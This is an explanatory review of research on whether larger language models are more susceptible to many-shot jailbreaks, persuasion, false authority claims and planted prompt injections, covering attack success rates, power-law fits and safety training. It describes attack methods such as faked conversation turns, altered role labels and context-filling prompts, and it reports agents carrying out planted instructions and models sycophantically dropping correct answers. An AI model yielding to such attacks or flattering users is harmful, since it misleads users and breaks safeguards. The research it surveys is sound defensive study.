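# How model size affects susceptibility to many-shot attacks, persuasion and false authority claims

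## Model size, learning from the prompt, and how susceptibility is measured

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. What a model writes depends partly on its training and partly on the text in front of it, so anyone who controls some of that text can influence the answer. A long run of examples, a persuasive appeal, a wrong hint or a false claim of expertise can lead a model to abandon a correct answer or help with something it would normally refuse. A model's susceptibility is how much such text changes its responses.

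Developers have improved their models in large part by making them bigger, so it matters whether larger models are more susceptible than smaller ones. Bigger models are more useful partly because they learn more from instructions and examples in the prompt. If that same ability makes them easier to sway, growth alone will not make them safer. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that attacks using long runs of harmful examples often worked with shorter prompts on larger models, and gives better learning from the prompt as a likely explanation. Larger models could also do the most harm. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers a different attack, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads for a user. Its conclusion is milder, that more capable models are not automatically more robust.

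A larger model could also be less susceptible, because it tends to have learned more and may be harder to talk out of something it has learned well. Only measurement can show whether susceptibility rises or falls with size, and the results depend a good deal on what the experimenter counts.

### The weights and the prompt

A model's size is its number of parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The "7B" in a model's name stands for seven billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each piece of text, so they have both a total count and an active count. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters, of which about 22 billion are active at a time.

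The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents or web pages. The context window limits the prompt's length, which is counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Anthropic, a window held around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, about the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models could take a million or more. Longer windows made room for attacks that need hundreds of examples.

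In-context learning is when a model picks up a task or pattern from the prompt, with no change to its weights. A model shown ten film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative", will usually mark an eleventh with one of those two labels. Each worked example is called a "shot".

At first, a model only learns to predict text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, either by giving it good responses to imitate or by reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that score well. This safety training changes the model's weights. An attacker's examples appear in the prompt instead, and they conflict with safety training whenever they show an assistant doing what that training discouraged.

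### Size, capability and generation

People use "scale" for at least three things, and much of the apparent disagreement about susceptibility comes from mixing them.

The cleanest way to study the effect of size is a within-family comparison, which compares models of different sizes that one developer has built in nearly the same way. In an early example, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) compared Google's PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. They could attribute differences between the models to size because the training data and procedure were the same. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the full paper behind Anthropic's summary, likewise compared sizes within the Claude 2.0 family, all of them trained with reinforcement learning. But Alibaba has not released the training data of its Qwen2.5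 models, which also went through several later stages of training, so outsiders cannot be certain that only size varies within that family.

General capability is how well a model does on broad tests. It rises with model size and with the amount and quality of training, so a small model with better training can beat an older, larger one. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ordered models by the computation used to train them, because that predicts performance better than parameter count does. They warned that such comparisons can mislead across model families, because developers divide computation differently between a bigger model and more data.

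Generation means how recent a model is. A newer model usually has new data and new safety training, which may include practice against attacks that worked on its predecessor. In the tests of planted instructions in *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded on 8.4% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, 26.3% with GPT-5 and 12.6% with the later GPT-5.4. Comparing only Nano and GPT-5 would suggest that larger models are more susceptible, while comparing only GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 would suggest that newer models are less so. We can't tell how much of either gap is due to size, because the comparison doesn't hold training fixed, even though OpenAI built all three models.

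The effect of size also depends on the kind of pressure, even within one model family. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), larger Qwen3 models generally lost less accuracy when the prompt contained distracting material. But Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, found inverse scaling (performance getting worse as models grow) when Qwen3 models had to ignore stray instructions in a document.

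### Four kinds of pressure

Repeated examples draw on in-context learning most directly. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with dozens or hundreds of examples of unwanted behaviour so that the model continues the pattern. Persuasive framing needs only one request or claim, worded to sway people through evidence, emotion or endorsement. Misleading cues are a looser group that includes wrong hints, stray instructions and users' mistaken opinions. Sycophancy is when a model agrees with a user's stated view because the user holds it. An authority claim presents a request or statement as coming from, or endorsed by, someone with expertise or power.

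These categories overlap. A made-up endorsement from a doctor, for example, is both an authority claim and a persuasion technique, and which label a study uses often depends on the literature its authors work in.

Being influenced by the prompt is not always a fault. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), every model tested scored highest when the user voiced a correct opinion, lowest when the user voiced a wrong one, and in between when the user only asked the question. A model that nothing in the prompt could influence would be immune to manipulation but also useless. A model should change its answer for good reasons, and it is harder to measure whether the reasons are good than whether the answer changed.

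### Attack success rate

The commonest measure is the attack success rate: the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which the model gives the unwanted response. "Attempts, or target requests" hides a large difference. Many studies try each request several times and count it as a success if any try works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the arithmetic. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

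1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

so an attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% after 90 tries. The model is no weaker on the ninetieth try than it was on the first.

The measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters harmful requests in languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the replies back into English. A rule that looked only for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%. Another language model, instructed to check whether each reply was specific and convincing, gave 2.7% for the same responses. When the researchers read 50 of the final replies from one model, they found that 31 merely restated the request in English, which is hardly a successful attack even though it isn't a refusal.

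Swings of that size raise the question of when two success rates can be compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and that each must estimate its quantity accurately. The paper gives the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a mismatch that adding patients would not fix. For model size, these conditions imply that a study should use the same requests, the same number of tries and the same judge for every size. The judge should also make the same kinds of error on a small model's muddled replies as on a large model's fluent ones, which few studies check.

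### Negative log-likelihood

A researcher can compute the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response, instead of sampling answers and counting the harmful ones. Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a lower value means the response is more likely.

Negative log-likelihood can reveal changes in rare behaviour that sampling may miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten examples in the prompt raise the probability of a harmful reply from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. A researcher who samples 100 replies with the examples and 100 without them will most likely measure a success rate of zero both times, but the negative log-likelihood falls from 11.5 to 6.9. Anil and colleagues chose the measure for this reason, and it let them describe the effect of many examples by a power law with an intercept (how unlikely the behaviour is at the start)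 and an exponent (how fast extra examples take effect).

A similar measure can reveal effects of size that counting misses. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave 56 models two-option questions and measured the "truth margin", which is the log-probability of the true answer minus that of a false one. A model switches to the false answer only if pressure shifts this margin by more than its starting value, so a low switching rate can come from a large starting margin or a small shift. Among models trained only to predict text, the switching rate showed no clear trend with size. Yet when models from the same family were compared under identical pressure, the larger one ended with the higher margin in 81.0% of cases. Size helped, but mostly on questions where the margin was too far from zero for the difference to change the model's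 answer.

The measure only works with access to a model's probabilities, so Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google DeepMind's models. It also tracks only one wording of a harmful reply, and the model might be more likely to use another. A larger raw shift doesn't always mean that a model is more susceptible, because models differ in how widely their log-probabilities spread. De Marez and colleagues found that later training made models shift further under pressure in raw units, but the difference almost disappeared when they divided each shift by the model's own spread.

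### What to divide by

Even with a fixed set of questions and a perfect judge, a ranking can turn on the denominator. The figures below are invented.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before pressure, of 100 questions | 40 | 90 |
| Correct answers lost under pressure | 10 | 18 |
| Loss as a share of all questions | 10% | 18% |
| Loss as a share of answers first correct | 25% | 20% |
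| Correct answers kept | 30 | 72 |

The large model loses nearly twice as many correct answers as a share of all questions, but the small model loses a larger share of the answers it initially had right. The two measures differ because the large model started with more correct answers. After the pressure, it still has more than twice as many as the small model.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) calculates the attack success rate only over items the model classified correctly, or requests it refused, before the attack, because a mistake on any other item might reflect weak ability rather than weak robustness. That seems right for most purposes, but it means that models are tested on different items. In that paper, the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused 55.6% of harmful requests before any attack and the largest refused 98.1%, so the large model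 was tested on many requests that the small one had already complied with. In the invented example, the large model's 90 correct answers may include 50 hard ones that it is unsure of. De Marez and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two models only on items that both get right without pressure.

A poorly chosen measure can show a large size effect even when the models differ little in susceptibility. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies a method that returns a set of possible answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Under peer pressure, the set included the right answer 96.0% of the time for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 45.2% for one with 3 billion, although the two models switched answers about equally often. Both models shared one confidence threshold, and when each had its own, the gap shrank from 51 percentage points to 8.

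### When a weak model only looks resistant

No choice of denominator separates resistance from incapacity. A model's answer may stay the same because the model missed the cue or because it could not produce the harmful answer, and both cases look like resistance in a table of results.

The flipped-label experiments of Wei and colleagues are an early example of small models missing a cue. They gave models classification tasks whose examples carried the wrong labels, then scored the answers against the correct labels, so a model that learned from the examples should score below 50%. Small models' scores hardly changed, while OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, a sign that it had learned from the examples. These models date from 2022 or earlier, and far smaller ones can now follow such patterns, but it can still be unclear whether a model that seems unaffected has resisted a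 cue or missed it.

In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose one of four labels for how confident scientists are in various climate claims. Google's Gemma-3 with 270 million parameters scored 54.2%, whether or not the user cited researchers who supposedly disagreed. The versions with 1 and 4 billion parameters fell to 0% when the user did so. The smallest model may have appeared the most resistant in its family only because it ignored the prompt. "High" was the correct label for 53.9% of the claims, so a model that answered "high" nearly every time, whatever the prompt contained, would score about the same. Counting only answers that were right beforehand would not reveal this, since the model's lucky answers would be counted and would stay the same under pressure. De Marez and colleagues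 guard against this by also requiring that a model produce the answer unaided at least once in 20 tries.

For harmful requests, the measurement problem is mostly in scoring the output. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that most earlier automatic judges gave high scores to replies from models that were willing to help but unable to say anything useful. Stricter judges remove those false successes, but they also make the score depend on ability. If success requires a competent answer, a larger model will tend to look more susceptible even when it is no more willing. In *Willing but Unable* (2026), models of every size almost never refused, yet a model with 3 billion parameters still trailed larger ones by roughly 50 to 70 percentage points on a sensitive coding task.

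One remedy is to report the two stages separately, as *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) did for agents that meet planted instructions while browsing the web. Depending on the setup, the agents began to follow the instructions 16% to 86% of the time but achieved the attacker's goal only 0% to 17% of the time. These were agents from early 2025, and their limited ability protected their users. That protection is probably shrinking, since GPT-5 finished the user's own task in 94.3% of attacked runs in the *INFUSE* tests and often carried out the planted instructions along the way.

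## How the effect of many examples grows with their number and with model size

Concern that larger models may be easier to manipulate comes in large part from one set of experiments on many-shot attacks, which Anil and colleagues first released in April 2024. Bad behaviour became steadily more likely as the number of examples of it increased. Anil and colleagues also report that larger models in one family responded faster to extra examples. There is much less evidence for this second finding than for the first, and an appendix to the same paper complicates it.

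### The experiments on Claude 2.0

The researchers generated the examples with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled the questions and answers, formatted them as an earlier conversation, and put the request they wanted answered at the end. They sent this invented conversation to the target model as a single message. In this basic form, the attack requires API access, because chat sites such as ChatGPT do not let users insert made-up assistant replies.

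Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, and they covered three kinds of behaviour. In one test, the researchers used four categories of requests that would break AI companies' usage policies. In another, they asked yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and the unwanted behaviour was answering as a person with that trait would. In the third, they asked ordinary questions on subjects like cooking and guitars and counted how often the model replied with an insult.

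Claude 2.0 also classified replies to the harmful requests as refusals or potentially harmful answers, using about a dozen labelled examples as a guide. Its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test replies. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Examples in the prompt | Deception | Illegal or regulated goods | Discrimination | Violent or hateful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
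| 4 | 0.39% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 0.00% |
| 16 | 5.86% | 0.39% | 1.95% | 0.00% |
| 64 | 36.72% | 31.25% | 33.20% | 13.67% |
| 128 | 51.17% | 39.84% | 64.45% | 28.91% |
| 205 | 72.66% | 57.42% | 67.58% | 39.06% |

The attack's success rate for deception rose from 0.39% with four examples to 72.66% with 205. All the percentages are multiples of 1/256, so the 0.39% was probably a single reply out of 256. With eight examples, no category had passed 1.2%, so a tester who stopped there would have had little reason to expect the later rise. Success was still rising at the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens.

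Other behaviours took fewer examples. About eight were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult the user half the time, and 256 brought the rate above 90%. On the personality questions, it gave the unwanted answer nearly every time with more than 128 examples. The number of examples needed to produce a behaviour therefore depends heavily on the behaviour.

### Format and topic

An attacker may not be able to copy the exact format of a conversation, because a company can strip the labels that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Anil and colleagues tried swapping the two labels, translating them, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". On the insults test, these changes moved the whole curve up or down but hardly changed how fast extra examples took effect. The altered formats seemed to help the attack, perhaps because they looked less like the conversations in the model's safety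 training.

The model apparently infers the role of unfamiliar labels from context. When the researchers replaced "user" and "assistant" with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange", the model's internal activity at those words came, within the first few exchanges, to resemble its activity at the normal labels.

The result on format may not extend beyond insults, however. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tried made-up labels on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The labels again left the effect of extra examples unchanged for insults, but they significantly weakened it for three sets of harmful questions. An unfamiliar format could therefore slow learning from the examples, at least in that model.

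The effect of harmful examples can depend on how the prompt presents them, as well as on how many there are. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a related effect, in which harmful answers on a narrow subject lead a model to misbehave on unrelated questions. Misbehaviour spread more widely when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue than when it presented the same answers as evidence to consult. Only some models were susceptible.

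The examples do not have to be on the same topic as the final request. For requests about deception, examples drawn only from discrimination failed, but a mixture of every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. In most other categories, leaving out the target topic made the attack somewhat less effective, though success still rose with the number of examples. Anil and colleagues concluded that variety matters and that a sufficiently long and varied prompt might work on almost any request.

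*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later tested open models from Meta and Alibaba and found that examples on many topics were not consistently more effective than examples on one. Kim and colleagues took their examples from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model write new ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that using new examples might matter, which would make the attack harder in practice because an attacker would need a large supply of new harmful text.

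### A power law

Anil and colleagues also tracked the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful responses, averaged over many requests. As the number of examples *n* grew, the average followed a simple formula:

NLL(*n*) = *C* *n*<sup>−*a*</sup> + *K*

*K* is the value that the NLL approaches as the number of examples grows without limit. If *K* is 0, enough examples make the response almost certain, but if *K* is 0.7, the probability of the response levels off at about a half. *C*, the intercept, is how far the NLL is above *K* when the prompt has one example.

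The exponent *a* determines how quickly extra examples close the distance to the floor. To halve the distance, an attacker must quadruple the number of examples if the exponent is 0.5, but only double it if the exponent is 1. When *K* is 0, plotting both quantities on logarithmic scales gives a straight line that falls more steeply for larger exponents. A positive *K* makes the line flatten out.

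The size of an NLL depends on the kind of response. For a yes-or-no question, a value of 0.1 means that the model gives the unwanted answer with a probability of about 90%. For the harmful requests, the NLL is the total over every token of a long written answer, and the plotted values are roughly 400 to 560. The model has almost no chance of producing exactly that text, even when the attack often works. The fall in the NLL is what matters, because it suggests that answers of that general kind have become more likely. For the same reason, *C* and *K* are only comparable between models when the researchers score the same responses.

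Anil and colleagues also tested the base model from which Anthropic trained Claude 2.0 on six sets of harmless questions about logic, general knowledge and common sense. The NLL of the target answers again fell as a power of the number of examples. The researchers took this as some evidence that the attack relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If it does, it could be difficult to remove the weakness without making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples. The evidence is indirect, because different processes can produce curves of the same shape, and power laws appear in many measurements of language models.

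Other researchers have since fitted the power law to other models. Ackerman and Panickssery found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 examples. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared the power law with three other formulas, one based on Bayes' theorem, on seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The power law's average error was 16.8% of the average probability, against 16.0% to 16.4% for the others, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The power law therefore describes the curves about as well as the other formulas, but these results do not favor it over them.

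The fit was also much worse for harmful requests than for personality questions. With Llama 3.1 405B, the power law's error was about 2% on the psychopathy questions and 35% on harmful requests. With Google's Gemma 2B, the error on harmful requests exceeded 100%. The error is divided by the average probability, which exaggerates it when a model rarely complies and may explain part of the gap. Still, power laws fit best for one-word answers, and forecasts of how a model will respond to dangerous requests deserve less confidence.

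### A toy model that predicts an exponent of 1

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model to explain why the effect of examples would follow a power law. It relies on attention, which a language model uses to carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. An attention head is a component that does this by taking a weighted average over earlier positions.

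The toy model processes a prompt in three stages:

1. The early layers of the network gather the information in each example at the example's last token.
2. One attention head gives equal weight to all these last tokens. If example *i* contributes a vector (a list of numbers) *v*<sub>*i*</sub>, the head's output is the average *h*<sub>*n*</sub> = (*v*<sub>1</sub> + … + *v*<sub>*n*</sub>)/*n*.
3. The later layers combine this average with the final question and produce an answer. The examples have no other influence on the answer.

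With few examples, the average depends a lot on which ones the attacker happened to choose. As the attacker adds more at random, it approaches *v*, the average over all possible examples. The variance of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, as it does for the average of repeated measurements.

The last step is to ask how this error affects the probability of a harmful answer. If the probability changed in a straight line with the head's output, errors in opposite directions would cancel on average. In general the relationship is curved, so they do not cancel completely, and what remains is proportional to the variance. For large *n*, the expected success rate is therefore approximately

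*L* + *c*/*n*

where *L* is the success rate with unlimited examples and *c* depends on the curvature and on how much the examples differ. The distance from the limit halves whenever the number of examples doubles, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. Provided that *L* is above zero, the NLL approaches its own floor at the same rate.

The appendix derives the same exponent in another way. Attention heads usually give some weight to a marker at the start of the text. As the number of examples, *n*, grows, the marker's share of the total weight shrinks roughly as 1/*n*, and so does its influence on the answer.

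The derivation shows that averaging over examples can produce a power law without any mechanism specific to harmful behaviour. It does not establish that real models work this way, and the authors left that test for future work. The toy formula fits the success rates in the table poorly. Choosing *L* and *c* to match the deception results at 64 and 128 examples gives a limit of about 66%, but the measured rate at 205 examples was 72.66%. The formula only holds for large *n*, so it might fit better with far longer prompts.

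Arora and colleagues object that the toy model gives the wrong shape for short prompts. Real curves often level off with very few examples as well as with very many, but a plain power law can level off only with very many. They conclude that the toy model must miss the real mechanism. Their comparison of formulas only modestly supports this argument, since formulas that level off at both ends were usually not significantly better.

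Under the toy model, a larger language model could have a different limit *L* or constant *c*, but the exponent would still be 1. If larger models have larger exponents, something the toy model leaves out must be the cause.

### Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family

Anil and colleagues attacked five models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and fitted a separate power law to each. On many tasks, the larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer examples for the attack to reach a given probability of success.

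A small increase in the exponent *a* can more than halve the number of examples an attacker needs. As a hypothetical example, suppose that *C* is 10 and *K* is 0 for two models, and that the attacker wants to reach an NLL of 1, which is a probability of about 37%. The attacker needs 10<sup>1/*a*</sup> examples, which is 100 if the exponent is 0.5 and about 46 if it is 0.6.

The gap widens as the attacker aims for a lower NLL. To reach an NLL of 5, the model with the smaller exponent needs four examples and the other needs about three. To reach an NLL of 0.5, or a probability of about 61%, they need 400 and about 147. A test with only a few examples could easily miss a difference in exponents that matters in a long prompt.

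A model's susceptibility at a given number of examples depends on its starting point as well as its exponent. Suppose the larger model resists better at first, with a *C* of 20 and an exponent of 0.6, while the smaller model keeps its *C* of 10 and exponent of 0.5. With 100 examples, the NLL is about 1.26 for the larger model and 1 for the smaller one, so the larger model is still harder to attack. The curves cross at 1,024 examples, after which the larger model is easier to attack. In the Claude 2.0 family, the larger models already needed fewer examples at the lengths tested, so any such crossing had already happened.

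This remains the most direct evidence that size itself increases susceptibility to many-shot attacks. The attack was the same throughout, and all five models came from one developer and had gone through reinforcement learning. But Anthropic labels the models on the graph only from "tiny" to "huge" and did not disclose their parameter counts, so readers cannot tell how much the exponent rises when a model doubles in size. The exponents appear only as slopes on a graph, without a table of values or error bars. In the conference's checklist, the authors explain that they preferred showing a trend on several datasets to measuring it precisely on one.

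It is also hard to tell how general the trend was. The paper reports it for "many tasks", but the main graph of model size shows a single set of curves. The text cites an appendix for the results on insults, but that appendix shows psychopathy questions and two harmless tasks, on an older family of models. The paper's description of the attack also changed, from "tends to be more effective on larger models" in April 2024 to "often" in the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

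### A joint law for examples and size

The older family in that appendix gives a different picture. It included models with up to 52 billion parameters, and Anil and colleagues looked for one formula that would cover every size. They began by changing the power law so that it also works for a prompt with no examples, where the plain version gives an infinite NLL:

NLL(*n*) = *C*(1 + *n*/*n*<sub>*c*</sub>)<sup>−*a*</sup> + *K*

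The new constant *n*<sub>*c*</sub> sets roughly how many examples it takes before the curve starts to fall quickly. With no examples, the NLL is now simply *C* + *K*. The researchers then let the floor depend on the number of parameters, *N*:

NLL(*n*, *N*) = *C*<sub>*n*</sub>(1 + *n*/*n*<sub>*c*</sub>)<sup>−*a*<sub>*n*</sub></sup> + *C*<sub>*N*</sub>(1 + *N*/*N*<sub>*c*</sub>)<sup>−*a*<sub>*N*</sub></sup>

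The first part of the formula depends only on the examples, and the second only on model size. A larger model has a lower floor but the same exponent for examples, *a*<sub>*n*</sub>. With six fitted constants, the formula closely matched the results for all model sizes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

Models of different sizes can need different numbers of examples even if their exponents are equal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first part is 10(1 + *n*)<sup>−0.5</sup> and that the floor is 0.5 for a small model and 0.2 for a large one. The small model then needs 399 examples to reach an NLL of 1, and the large one needs about 155. The large model reaches an NLL of 0.4 after about 2,500 examples, but the small one never does, because its floor is 0.5. Under either law, then, a larger model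 can be easier to steer with examples.

The laws explain the effect of model size differently. If the exponent rises with size, larger models learn faster from the examples, and a long enough prompt can overcome a better starting point. Under the joint law, each extra example lowers the NLL by the same amount in every model, and models differ only in the floor. On a harmless task, the floor can be expected to fall with size because larger models assign correct answers a higher probability to begin with. That reason doesn't apply to harmful responses, which safety training aims to make less likely. If safety training raised the floor more in larger models, they could end up less susceptible even with the same exponent.

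A lower floor could also be mistaken for a larger exponent. In the example above, both models have a true exponent of 0.5, but drawing a straight line on logarithmic scales between the values at 8 and 128 examples, as if there were no floor, gives apparent exponents of about 0.37 for the small model and 0.43 for the large one. The paper does not say whether the fits for the five Claude 2.0 models allowed for a floor, so this error could account for some of the reported trend. Publishing the fitted values of all three constants would help show whether it does.

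The joint law failed on the psychopathy questions, the only test of unwanted behaviour in that appendix. The version without size matched each model's curve well, so the problem was in combining the sizes. Perhaps the exponent varied with size on that test, or the floor did not fall smoothly as models grew, but the authors do not say which. Their evidence that the exponent does not depend on size therefore comes only from harmless tasks, and applying that finding to attacks would be a guess.

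Comparing models from different developers does not resolve the question either. Anil and colleagues gave the psychopathy questions to Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). With enough examples, all five gave the unwanted answer nearly 100% of the time, in no clear order of size. Differences in training could hide an effect of size, and the models can't be told apart by success rate once they are all close to 100%.

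### Later tests across model sizes

All those results are from 2024 or earlier. Anil and colleagues warned other AI developers about the attack before publishing, and Anthropic added protections to its own systems, so newer models may have specific training or filters against it. Later public tests mostly measure success rates on open models and do not show a consistent effect of size.

Kim and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests. They used 50 clearly harmful requests, repeated each experiment five times with the examples in a different order each time, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the replies. The table shows the success rates for prompts that began with an ordinary instruction to be helpful.

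| Model | 256 harmful examples | 512 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0% | 78.0% |

In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest of these models was by far the most susceptible, while among the Llama models the attack worked only on the largest. At 512 examples, the models ranked in the same order when the prompt began with either of two instructions designed to undermine their safety training. All the models faced the same attacker, but they may have been trained differently, especially the Llama models, which come from two releases. Meta also reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, and this training may have worked better at some sizes than at others.

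The pattern was less regular for shorter prompts that opened with a hostile instruction. When the prompt asked the model to play an unrestricted role and gave one example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 78.8% of requests, compared with 21.0% for the 7-billion one and 4.9% for the 72-billion one. Researchers who test different prompt lengths could therefore reach different conclusions about the effect of model size.

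The sudden jumps at 512 examples also don't look like a smooth power law. At that point the prompt was about 128,000 tokens long, the most that these models could accept. To separate the number of examples from prompt length, Kim and colleagues compared short examples with long ones, using the role-playing instruction. When 128 examples took up about a quarter of the maximum length, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 4.4% of requests and Llama 3.1 70B with 4.2%. When 128 longer examples took up the full length, the rates were 92.0% and 88.3%.

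Harmless material could have a similar effect. With 512 innocent questions and answers in place of the harmful ones, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 70.8% of the requests and Llama 3.1 70B with 33.1%. Harmful examples raised these figures to 86.6% and 84.8%, so the content mattered, particularly for Llama. In some other conditions, harmless examples or even meaningless filler text worked better than harmful examples, so imitation of the examples cannot be the whole explanation.

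Very long prompts seem to weaken a model's refusals in some general way, beyond the effect of the examples themselves. Arora and colleagues noticed that many models' predictions deteriorated near the end of the context window, so they discarded the last tenth of each prompt before fitting their curves. Kim and colleagues found their largest effects near the end of the window. Kim's results are therefore a fair measure of what happens when someone fills the window, but a poor test of whether larger models learn faster from examples.

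Kim and colleagues also question the use of NLL. For Llama 3.1 8B, the NLL of harmful answers fell steadily as examples accumulated, while the success rate stayed near zero at most lengths. NLL tends to fall in long contexts anyway, because models generally predict text better when they have more of it. A steeper fall in NLL in a larger model could therefore reflect better prediction in general, with no practical increase in harmful replies. But risk can also rise while the success rate stays at zero. A convincing study of size would need to report both measures and include harmless examples of the same length for comparison.

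Other attacks also give mixed results. *PANDAS* (2025) tested strengthened many-shot attacks on five open models and found that more examples did not always help, possibly because some models had been trained against prompts of a particular length. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) used forged conversation turns without long runs of examples. The attack's success rose with model size in most of the open families tested but fell in Llama 3.

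The security company Adversa AI ran a broader test using a different attack that exploits in-context learning. It covered 100 combinations of model and reasoning setting across 17 developer groups. Thirty-six resisted every attempt, and about as many failed every time against at least one of the attack's ten variants. According to the company, the developer predicted vulnerability better than parameter count did. Many developers don't disclose parameter counts, so that comparison must leave out some models or rely on estimates. Still, such a wide split would be expected if developers' training and safeguards now matter more than size.

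No one appears to have published a repeat of the Claude 2.0 comparison that measures exponents at several sizes within another model family. Arora and colleagues studied Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, but they reported how well each formula fitted, not whether the exponent rose with size. They also trained small models from scratch on artificial data, giving each the same amount of computation. Longer examples made in-context learning more efficient in these models, especially in the larger ones. This offers some support for a link between size and learning from the prompt, but little evidence about attacks on full-sized assistants, because the largest model had only 114 million parameters and no harmful requests to refuse.

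## What safety training changes in learning from examples

Safety training could protect a model from many-shot attacks by making harmful answers less likely from the start, which raises the intercept *C* of the power law. An attacker would then need more examples but could still succeed. Training would protect the model better if it weakened the model's tendency to learn harmful behaviour from examples, which would lower the exponent *a*. It could also raise the floor *K*, which limits how likely a harmful answer can become.

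Raising the intercept may also protect larger models less, if they have larger exponents, as the Claude 2.0 comparison suggests. When *K* is 0, doubling *C* multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by 2<sup>1/*a*</sup>, which is 4 for an exponent of 0.5 and about 3.2 for an exponent of 0.6.

### Ordinary and targeted training in 2024

Anil and colleagues fitted the power law at several stages of two kinds of safety training, imitation of good responses and reinforcement learning. They measured insults under both methods and deception only under reinforcement learning. In every case the intercept rose and the exponent did not fall. (The caption under these graphs has the intercept falling, but the text and the curves show the negative log-likelihood rising.) Reinforcement learning can make a model more or less certain of everything it writes, which would by itself shift the measurements,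 but they ran further tests and ruled this out as the main cause.

The researchers then trained models on the attack itself. In the imitation version, the training data paired attacks of up to ten examples with harmless replies. In the reinforcement version, which used a smaller member of the Claude 2.0 family, similar attacks replaced the usual harmful requests, and a second model scored the replies and penalised harmful ones. Both versions raised the intercept and left the exponent largely unchanged. Devoting up to half of the reinforcement prompts to attacks made no qualitative difference, and the floor *K* did not shift noticeably.

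The same training did flatten the curve for examples of good behaviour. Adding more of them to the prompt eventually stopped making good answers more likely, presumably because the model already behaved that way. So this kind of training can change an exponent, but it didn't change the exponent for the attack.

Anil and colleagues concluded that more training of the same kind would increase the number of examples a many-shot attack needs but would not prevent the attack. That increase might be enough to protect a model with a short context window. But attackers can combine the examples with other techniques that lower the intercept again, which reverses much of the increase. The researchers left open whether a different kind of training would work better. Their tests of targeted imitation also stopped at 30 examples, a short range for predicting what happens at several hundred.

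### A Bayesian explanation

Arora and colleagues suggest why training might change the starting point and little else. They describe learning from a prompt using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs from evidence. In their account, the model behaves as though one of several possible behaviours had produced the text so far, and each example is evidence about which one.

Take just two behaviours, harmful (H) and safe (S). Before any examples, the model gives them prior probabilities *ρ*<sub>H</sub> and *ρ*<sub>S</sub>. A given harmful example has probability *P*<sub>H</sub> if the behaviour is harmful and a lower probability, *P*<sub>S</sub>, if it is safe. The derivation assumes that the examples are independent and identical, so the probability of seeing *n* of them is *P*<sub>H</sub><sup>*n*</sup> under the harmful behaviour and *P*<sub>S</sub><sup>*n*</sup> under the safe one.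 By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the behaviour is harmful is then

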